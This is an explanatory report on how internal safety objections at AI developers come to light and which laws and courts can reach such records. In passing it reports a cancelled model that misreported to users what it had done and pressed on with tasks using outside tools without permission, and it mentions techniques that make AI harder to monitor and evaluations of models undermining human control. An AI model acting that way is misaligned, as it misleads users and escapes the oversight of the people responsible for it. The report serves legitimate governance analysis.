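The general worry was already public by then. In September the head of alignment at Anthropic had written on the social network X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He could say this under his own name because the company's chief executive was also arguing for a slower pace. The anonymous sources were describing what unreleased models did in tests and accusing executives of being out of touch, both of which are much riskier for an employee to do openly.

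### Sutskever's memo about Sam Altman

Lawsuits have produced fuller evidence, but much later. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, wrote a 52-page memo about the chief executive, Sam Altman. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified to collecting evidence for about a year. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within days it agreed to reinstate him and resign.

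Most of the memo was about Altman's conduct, so it was only partly an objection to a risky proposal. But one section concerned review by OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that checked models before release. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about what the company's lawyer Jason Kwon thought of sending a model to the board.

Murati later gave her own account of what appears to be the same episode. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports her testimony that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. According to AI Directory, she checked with Kwon, found that his account did not match Altman's, and made sure that the model went through the review anyway. She therefore caught the problem before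 release by asking one colleague.

The *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, sworn testimony given on 1 October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, describes how he wrote and sent the memo. He had already discussed his concerns with three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and at least one of them then asked for supporting screenshots. He sent the memo only to these three. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions about Altman's conduct.

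Sutskever also sent the memo as a disappearing e-mail because he was afraid it would leak. The memo helped to remove the head of a leading AI developer for a few days, and it could have left very little trace, but it survived and became an exhibit in the case. Sutskever had written a similar memo about Greg Brockman, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever's lawyers had a copy, but Musk's lawyers had not received it by the time of the deposition. Musk's lawyers complained that they should have had it, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for it.

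At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about the memo's evidence and found some of it weak. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said the process that led to Altman's removal was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

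Toner described the board's reasons as broader than a dispute over any one model. She testified that there was no single cause and that the problem was a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever later signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He told the court he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, a reason that doesn't depend on whether the memo was accurate.

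The directors had earlier been unable to rely on what they heard about safety approvals. In winter 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told them that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also had not told the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. A director with access to a record of the committee's sign-offs could have checked all of this in a few minutes. That record would have been more useful to the board than a long memo of second-hand reports, and fairer to Altman if any of the accusations were wrong.

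Sutskever's deposition was public by early November 2025, when Sun (2025) described it in *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*. That was about two years after Altman's dismissal, although the press had already mentioned the memos. The jury heard Sutskever and Murati's testimony in May 2026. This evidence came out through Musk's lawsuit, not through an investigation of OpenAI's safety reviews. Musk had sued over the company's change from a nonprofit to a business, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* explains, and the reasons for Altman's dismissal happened to be relevant to the case.

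### Meta's safety staff and AI companions

The Meta documents also came out through a lawsuit that began over other issues. New Mexico sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithms were addictive and that it failed to protect children from online predators. In January 2024 Meta's staff were discussing chatbots that could act as romantic companions. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, wanted to block adults from creating such characters because "it sexualizes minors". The Western Journal, a conservative American website, republished these quotations from The Guardian's reporting.

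Other safety staff objected more generally to building chatbots for companionship, including romantic and sexual conversations, according to a Reuters report carried by DZRH, a Philippine broadcaster. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes a message from another exchange, in which an employee wrote that the staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that would turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had resisted.

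The state might never have seen these messages, which were in Meta's files. It had to ask a judge to include chatbot records in the case, and the judge granted the request on 7 November 2025. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Meta had argued the request was unworkable with only two months left for gathering evidence. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reports that the state put the messages in a court filing that became public on 26 January 2026, two years after Sinha wrote.

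New Mexico alleged that Meta had rejected its safety staff's recommendations, "driven by Zuckerberg", its chief executive. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the state of selecting documents to give a false impression. He had some basis for objecting to the simplest reading of the allegation, because messages in those documents indicate that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors, even though he rejected parental controls. A summary of a February 2024 meeting records his view that the company should stress general principles of choice and non-censorship.

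A plaintiff chooses the passages that help its case, so readers of a filing can't easily tell whether the company had a good answer that the state left out. Readers could tell if Meta had kept each objection together with management's reasons for rejecting it. Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (April 2026) described a jury's finding that Meta's platform had violated consumer protection law, but that verdict doesn't show what the jurors thought of the dispute over AI companions.

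### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he wrote that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

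Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, and Coxon did not answer its questions either. Coxon had accused the companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", so the disagreement was about whether Anthropic did what it said.

Coxon may have made the same argument to Anthropic's management in writing many times, or never. If he did, nobody has published the documents or the replies. The posts show what he believed when he left, but they don't show when he formed those views or single out a model or a decision. An internal form for objecting to a release would have suited him badly, because he objected to the race itself. Even a conscientious executive could only have replied by defending the company's strategy.

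### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a four-page letter giving their account of events. They addressed it to three bodies that advise on or oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports what each of them wrote on social media.

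Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. In the letter, the three say that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was working out its policies as it went along.

Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's e-mail. She had access to the account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department failed to do so. She later clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

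Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. According to Korbak and colleagues, he discussed this work with directors and senior executives, consulted his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

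OpenAI rejected that explanation. On 9 October, it announced that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It did not disclose what the violations were or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

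Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule about confidential information while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Outsiders can't choose between these explanations because they have neither the investigation's findings nor the researchers' messages. The letter also doesn't identify a decision that any of the three had formally opposed before losing their jobs. In Thomas Boyatt's and Arthur Purcell's cases at the State Department, by contrast, the punishment followed an identifiable dissent.

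On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported on a technique, used in the Astra model, that could make AI harder to monitor. The researchers denied leaking to the publication. They also mentioned rumours of a "shared board-level memo", which they said nobody at OpenAI had raised with them. The public doesn't know whether the memo exists, who wrote it or what it was about.

Better records might have settled much of this dispute. Dated notes could show whether Balesni's managers approved what he shared or told him to stop. A written statement of reasons would have given Korbak something to contest. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help staff know in advance what they may share. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next. That warning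 could discourage people from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is correct.

### Speed and proof

The table compares the routes by which these disputes became public.

| Dispute | What people wrote at the time, and who held it | How outsiders learned of it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of OpenAI's tests | E-mails to executives; OpenAI and whoever showed them to the newspaper | Leak to the New York Times | Months after the warning |
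| Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic | Not known | Anonymous interviews with Axios | The debate was still going on |
| Sutskever's memo | 52 pages; three directors, and later lawyers | Musk's lawsuit | About two years |
| AI companions at Meta | E-mails, messages and a meeting summary; Meta | New Mexico's lawsuit | About two years |
| Coxon's resignation | Not known | His own posts | Immediate, but not known how long he had objected |
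| OpenAI's dismissed researchers | Earlier messages not public | Press report, then their own letter | About a week between the two |

The objections that became public fastest came with the least proof. Mills's sources and Coxon reached the public while the companies could still change course, but neither provided internal documents. The two lawsuits produced dated messages and sworn answers from Sutskever to hostile questions, but about two years after the original decisions. The lawsuits were possible only because somebody had a legal claim and the money to pursue it.

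The leaked e-mails fall between these extremes. A newspaper could read the actual warning within months, but the public has only the newspaper's description of it. The employees who provided the evidence also had to talk to reporters without permission, a personal risk that routinely copying the warning to the board would have spared them.

### Where a formal record would have helped

A formal dissent record would probably have helped most in the dispute over monitoring at OpenAI. The executives already had the warning in writing, so another form addressed to them would have achieved little. But if the rules had required a copy to go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, its members could have asked, while the tests were still under way, why the timetable mattered more than monitoring. An executive who expected directors to read the reply would also have had a reason to discuss monitoring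 in it. The committee might still have accepted the deadline, but the record would then have shown who made that choice and why.

A record of internal dissent would have changed less at OpenAI in 2023, because the independent directors already knew about Sutskever's complaint and had asked him to write it down. They struggled to prove it and then to persuade everyone else. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly about Altman's removal, but the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. A well-kept file of safety approvals might have persuaded more of the staff, though many had other reasons to want Altman back.

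At Meta, the people in charge of child safety raised the objections, and the state alleges that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally rejected their recommendations. If he did, a dissent channel would have ended with someone who had already decided. Whether Meta's directors knew about the objections is not public. Requiring such objections to go to the board would have mattered only if the directors were willing to challenge Zuckerberg.

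For the staff who spoke to Axios, the main benefit of recording dissent would be more precise objections. The leaders of both companies know that some employees are frightened, and several have said they share the fear. They may not know, for example, that four people who tested a particular model think a particular safeguard fails. An objection this specific would be easier to answer and, if it proved mistaken, easier to dismiss.

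### Objections that never surface

All these cases became public because something went wrong, somebody sued, or somebody left. Journalists have little reason to write about an engineer who predicted a disaster that never happened, and they are unlikely to hear about one whose manager agreed and promptly fixed the problem.

Suppose staff at a company raise 100 objections in a year. Managers change their plans in response to 40 and reject the other 60. Of those 60, 57 prove unnecessary and three correctly warn of an accident. If reporters find out about two of those three and only one of the other 97, then two-thirds of the objections the public knows about will be rejected warnings that came true, compared with 3 per cent of all objections at the company. These numbers are invented, but the publicly known objections at a real company could be just as unrepresentative, and nobody outside can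 check.

Which objections become public also depends on where people work. Meta's messages are public because of New Mexico's lawsuit. None of the disputes above comes from Google or a Chinese developer, but staff there may still have objected.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Astra was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, and calls it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for such reasons.

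Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

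The New York Times published its story about the two employees' e-mails the next day. The two reports give opposite impressions of how OpenAI treats warnings from its staff. They are compatible, because the executives dismissed the e-mails before the attack on Hugging Face and cancelled the model after it, when another incident would have been far more embarrassing. The cancellation also reflects well on OpenAI, so the company had a reason to discuss it that did not apply to the e-mails.

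Even in this case, outsiders know very little about the objection. The names of the researchers who raised the concerns, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the name of the person who made the final decision are not public. The researchers may have argued for weeks against colleagues who wanted to launch on time, or the test results may have been so poor that nobody defended the model and there was no dissent to record.

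## Who could obtain the record later

OpenAI's directors could probably get the papers on the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra if they asked. Shareholders, regulators, outside evaluators and courts have weaker claims, or claims that arise only after something has gone wrong. The rules are mostly American because Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations with headquarters in San Francisco.

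### Directors

Delaware law lets a director examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role. A company that refuses has to prove that the purpose is improper. It usually can't withhold its lawyers' advice, because Delaware courts treat directors as joint clients of those lawyers. The main exceptions are when the director has openly become the company's opponent and when the board has handed the matter to a separate committee.

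A director still has to know what to ask for. In the invented case, a director who asked for every written objection to the March launch would receive the safety researcher's message and the executive's reply, but one who read only the board papers might never learn that the message existed.

Board minutes probably wouldn't help someone looking for a record of dissent. They usually list who attended, which documents the board received and what it decided. Company lawyers tend to advise against attributing remarks to individuals, so "the board discussed the safety of the proposed release" could describe a brief formality or a long argument.

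A director who disagrees often has a legal reason to insist that the dissent be recorded. The Model Business Corporation Act, an American Bar Association template that more than half of US states have used for their own company law, treats every director present at a meeting as having agreed to the board's decisions. To avoid this, a director must object at the start to holding the meeting, have a dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or give written notice of it before the meeting ends or immediately afterwards. A director who voted in favour can't use these exceptions.

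Suppose one of seven directors argues against a release for an hour but stays silent during the vote, and the minutes record only that the board approved. Under the model act, that director counts as having approved it. The director could not correct the record after a disaster, because the deadline passed when the meeting ended. The rule gives directors a strong reason to file a dated dissent, and employees have no equivalent.

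Delaware has not adopted the general presumption. Its narrower rule, for unlawful dividends and share purchases, lets directors escape personal liability by having their dissent entered in the minutes. A director of Anthropic or OpenAI who opposed a launch but left that dissent out of the minutes would therefore not automatically lose the argument, but would have little other evidence to show a court several years later.

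### Shareholders

Shareholders in a Delaware company can inspect some of its records before deciding whether to sue. Judges used to order companies to hand over e-mails when the formal records didn't contain enough information. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right to a list of mostly formal documents, including board minutes, materials the board received in connection with its actions, and questionnaires about directors' independence. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity".

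A court can still order a company to produce other records, but only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and offers clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary. If the company kept no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

The researcher's message to the executive isn't on the list, but a shareholder could probably obtain it if someone had attached it to the board's papers for a vote on the launch. The case is less clear for staff feedback on Anthropic's risk reports, which the company's policy is to send to the board. A shareholder could argue that the feedback is board material, and the company could answer that the board took no action on it, since under the policy directors are usually informed only after the decision.

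Employees who own shares may have even less access, because private companies often ask them to waive inspection rights when they receive stock.

### Boeing's minutes

Shareholders mostly want such records for lawsuits accusing directors of failing to oversee the company. Under a doctrine from the 1996 *Caremark* case, directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about the company's central risks, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Shareholders seldom win these cases.

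The lawsuit over Boeing's 737 MAX was an exception. One of these aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Shareholders used their inspection rights to obtain more than 44,000 documents, totalling over 630,000 pages, and then sued the directors.

In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed the main claim to proceed. Taking the shareholders' allegations as true, as judges must at that stage, she found that no board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety, that the board didn't discuss safety regularly, and that employees' safety complaints had no established route to the directors. Much of the evidence was what the minutes and board papers left out. If the formal records a company hands over don't mention a discussion, Delaware judges may infer at this early stage that it didn't take place.

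The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and to create an ombudsperson's office where some employees could raise concerns.

Since the Boeing case, lawyers who favour brief minutes have also had to consider the risk of recording too little. But the directors there needed evidence that they had discussed safety, not that anyone had disagreed. An AI developer could provide that kind of evidence with a standing agenda item and a paragraph in the minutes on each quarter's test results. Recording a specific warning is riskier for directors, because it could support the other kind of *Caremark* claim, that they knew of a danger and ignored it.

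The 2025 changes would probably give shareholders far fewer documents in a similar case. Shareholders would still get the board's minutes and papers, which mattered most against Boeing's directors, but they would find it harder to trace a warning that a manager had not passed on.

### What a stock-market listing would change

Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. OpenAI plans to do so in 2027 or sooner, according to press reports cited in Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups that monitor OpenAI's restructuring. Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Shareholders can sue to enforce that balance only if they own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, the minimum is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a company worth $500 billion, listing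 would lower the minimum from $10 billion to $2 million.

A listed company must also publish regular reports on its material risks, and investors can sue if those reports are misleading. Suppose the developer in the invented case had told investors that its safeguards reliably prevented criminal hacking. The researcher's 9 failures in 40 attempts would then be evidence that an executive knew otherwise. But investors generally can't demand documents until a judge finds their complaint strong enough to proceed, so they would first have to learn about the problem some other way.

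Employees of listed companies have federal protection when they report suspected fraud against shareholders. The board's audit committee must also provide a confidential, anonymous way for them to raise concerns about accounting. Neither rule covers an employee who merely thinks a model is too dangerous to release.

### California's anonymous channel

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to provide an anonymous internal channel for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report through it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

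The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. This comes closer to a mandatory dissent record than anything else in the American AI laws, because the board receives both the warning and the company's response. The quarterly schedule isn't tied to a launch, though, so directors might not read a March warning until June.

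The law also covers few of the warnings a safety team might want to give. A danger must meet the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It must also arise from a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

LawAI reads this definition as excluding any cyberattack that a person directs, however large. If so, the researcher couldn't rely on it to warn that criminals might use the model to attack a hospital, because they would be directing the attack. LawAI also expects the high threshold to discourage people from reporting, since the harm from a new kind of risk is very hard to estimate in advance.

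It isn't clear which employees the law covers. The definition might include anybody who works on information security or only the members of a safety team, and it leaves out contractors, who often do safety testing. An employee needs only good faith to submit a report, but must have "reasonable cause" for her belief to be protected from retaliation. Someone who honestly sent in a weak warning could lose her anonymity and have no claim under this law if the company punished her.

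If an employee with a claim shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. But according to LawAI, the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the law's other rules. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so possible damages in a lawsuit would deter it more than the fine.

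### What California's officials can see

California doesn't automatically receive what employees put in the internal channel. Employees may report to the state's attorney general themselves, and from 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of such reports. Normally every three months, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the state gets no underlying test data and has no independent way to check the summary. If the developer left an objection out of its assessment, the objection would be missing from the summary too.

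An internal objection could still matter under the law, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. To test that defence, the attorney general would want to know whether anyone had told the company that the statement was wrong. However, the law's only retention rule requires a company to keep whatever it removed from a published document for five years, which doesn't cover internal messages that never appeared in any draft.

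### New York and possible federal rules

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that amendments signed in March 2026 removed most of the provisions that would have revealed internal objections. The act no longer protects employees, contractors and corporate officers who report safety concerns, and it no longer requires an annual independent audit. Employees in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law, which LawAI describes as broader than California's because it also covers contractors and dangers to even a single person.

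The amended act gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the same kind of quarterly summaries that California receives. Unlike California's law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets the office consider additional reporting requirements, including information after a critical safety incident. The office could perhaps use this power to ask a developer for any internal warnings that preceded an accident, without waiting for a new law.

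New York will also know which companies to ask, because large developers must register there. California has no register, and whether its law covers a company depends on how much computing power the company has used to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI from public information as a large developer under California's law.

Congress could override both states' laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would let the federal government stop a release but would displace state AI laws. Employees could gain or lose, depending on whether the federal law included a channel like California's.

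### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code, the developer of a model that poses "systemic" risks gives the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, when that reasoning would no longer hold, and how the company decided to go ahead.

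A company's account of how it made a decision is a natural place to mention an objection, but the code requires only that the company state whether outsiders' input informed the decision. The code also encourages a healthy culture in which staff can challenge decisions about risk and are protected when they raise concerns, but a company could have such a culture without keeping a record of any particular challenge.

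The AI Office can request technical documentation and further information, and can evaluate a model itself. Under the code, developers should keep the main documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, twice the five years required in California. OpenAI has made its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the code, so the subsidiary's directors oversee systemic risk for European purposes. A European official might therefore question a board that took no part in the original argument in San Francisco.

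European officials know less about models that a company uses only internally. According to Kwon and Casper, the main document for such models is the company's general safety framework, because the detailed reports become due when a model goes on the market. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies disclose much more, including how employees can report incidents and how the company responds, but their examples don't include disagreements among staff about whether to use a model.

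| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Main documents | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal risk assessments | Much the same | Technical documentation; under the code, a report with reasons for going ahead |
| How long to keep them | Redacted passages for five years | Redacted passages for five years | Main documentation for ten years under the code |
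| Who receives or requests them | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general enforces | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | AI Office |
| Employee channel in the AI law | Anonymous, with answers shared with directors | None | None; general whistleblower rules apply |
| Duty to record disagreement as such | No | No | No |

### The attorneys general and OpenAI's safety committee

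The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have a claim on OpenAI's records. In October 2025 they allowed the company to restructure in exchange for about twenty commitments, which Not For Private Gain goes through one by one. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation still appoints the directors of the business, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

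A written answer to an objection could show that directors had broken that last commitment, for example if it recorded that they approved a launch over a safety warning because a competitor was about to gain customers. The commitment binds directors, not executives, so an executive who gave the same answer by e-mail wouldn't breach it, but the attorneys general might ask whether the directors had seen the exchange.

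The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. These requests sound like successful dissents. The public knows about them only because of Elon Musk's lawsuit, and doesn't know which models they concerned or what had worried the committee.

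The agreements require OpenAI's leaders to meet the attorneys general regularly, and one provision lets the California attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The content of the meetings isn't public. The contract that gives the committee its right of approval isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee has any staff of its own. Its part-time members may have trouble finding an objection that executives haven't brought to them. The report's writers opposed parts of the restructuring and are pressing for stricter oversight, but several of their complaints concern documents that OpenAI could publish.

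### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can now see some internal records while a company is still deciding what to do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company said it did this because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. METR's team, however, has no legal powers and depends on the company's agreement.

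Anthropic can redact the METR team's reports but can't veto them, whereas it could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. According to METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR could say that information had been removed and whether its findings depended significantly on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

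These rights would help if Anthropic removed an internal objection that had influenced METR's conclusion. METR could tell readers that the conclusion rested on evidence they couldn't see, but readers wouldn't know whether that evidence was a test result or an employee's warning.

Employee-like access doesn't automatically include other employees' objections, because Anthropic's policy gives ordinary staff no right to read one another's feedback on a risk report. METR has seen more than the minimum, including the stress-testing team's draft review of an earlier report and, for the August report, what METR calls "extensive other non-public data". A clear right to read all written feedback on a risk report would settle whether the access covers objections.

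### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The protocols also cover discussions with employees and how disputes are handled.

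The assignments mostly concern how models behave, not how executives make decisions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. An employee who thought those tests were misleading would be an obvious person for Transluce to interview, while one who accepted the results but thought the company should delay the launch would be less relevant to its assignment.

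OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refused to show Apollo documents on a disputed decision, Apollo could report the refusal as one of those limits.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The difference matters for finding objections, because an evaluator limited to a fixed list of documents can read a disputed test but might miss the argument about it that a search of internal messages could turn up.

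Evaluators also have little legal protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, recommended both whistleblower protections and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators. California then passed whistleblower protections, but LawAI notes that the law doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation, even when they help a government investigation. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could decline to renew their agreement.

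### Courts and lawyers' privilege

Courts can make a company disclose more than any of these readers can, but they get involved last. In a federal civil lawsuit, each side can demand any relevant document that isn't privileged, as long as the demand is proportionate to the importance of the dispute. If the hospital group in the invented case sued the developer for negligence, it could demand what the company wrote about the safeguard and subpoena former employees and outside evaluators. The judge might order the parties to keep the documents confidential, in which case the hospital group's lawyers could read the researcher's message long before the public, if it ever became public.

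Attorney-client privilege is the main ground for withholding such a message. In *Upjohn* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can protect confidential communications between a company's lawyers and employees at any level, if their purpose is to obtain legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the hospital's lawyers could still ask the researcher under oath how often the safeguard failed. The privilege belongs to the company, so she couldn't waive it on her own.

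Copying in a lawyer doesn't make a message privileged, because courts look at the message's purpose. If the researcher had written to the executive asking for six weeks and copied in a lawyer, the company would probably have to hand the message over. If she had instead written to the lawyer, on the executive's instructions, to ask whether the failures could make the company liable, that message would probably be privileged, even with the same figures in it. The hospital could still obtain the spreadsheet of test results, but it might never see the dated document proving that the executive had read her warning.

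The company also first decides which documents are privileged. It gives the other side a list of the documents it is withholding, with a brief description of each, and the other side has to contest doubtful entries. An entry reading "e-mail requesting legal advice about product launch" wouldn't show that an employee had asked for a delay. If the list had thousands of entries, the other side's lawyers might not challenge the one that mattered.

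Companies sometimes fail when they try to protect a whole investigation from disclosure by having their lawyers commission it. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though a law firm had directed the work, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. An AI developer whose policy required a red-team review before every launch would have the same difficulty claiming that the review was done to help its lawyers.

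Privilege can also keep objections from evaluators, because showing a confidential legal document to an outsider can end its protection. A company that gave a privileged memo to an evaluator such as METR might later have to give it to people suing the company, so a cautious lawyer would advise withholding it.

### Deleted chats

A company can lose a record entirely by deleting it. In antitrust cases against Google, courts examined the company's internal chats, many of which were deleted after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting. When Google had a duty to preserve evidence, it left employees to decide which conversations to keep.

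In March 2023 Judge James Donato, hearing claims about Google's app store, found that the company had intended to subvert the process by which parties obtain evidence. He later told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found against the company in December.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. He wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail. The Justice Department had also accused Google of training employees to copy lawyers into sensitive e-mails and add a request for advice. Mehta imposed no penalty for this conduct, because a penalty would not have changed his conclusion on whether Google had broken the law. In April 2025 a third judge, Leonie Brinkema, wrote in a case about online advertising that Google's deletion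 of evidence and misuse of privilege might well deserve sanctions, but that she didn't need to impose any.

Google lost all three cases on the main questions despite the missing chats, but the plaintiffs had millions of other documents and years of market data. In a dispute over one model launch, the key evidence might be a single exchange between two people. If that exchange had been deleted, a jury could infer that it was damaging but couldn't infer details such as a safeguard failing in 9 of 40 attempts.

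A company's duty to preserve evidence begins only when it reasonably expects a lawsuit. From then on, it must suspend automatic deletion of anything relevant. If it doesn't and electronic records are lost, federal courts can impose the most severe penalties only if they find that the company intended to deprive the other side of the records.

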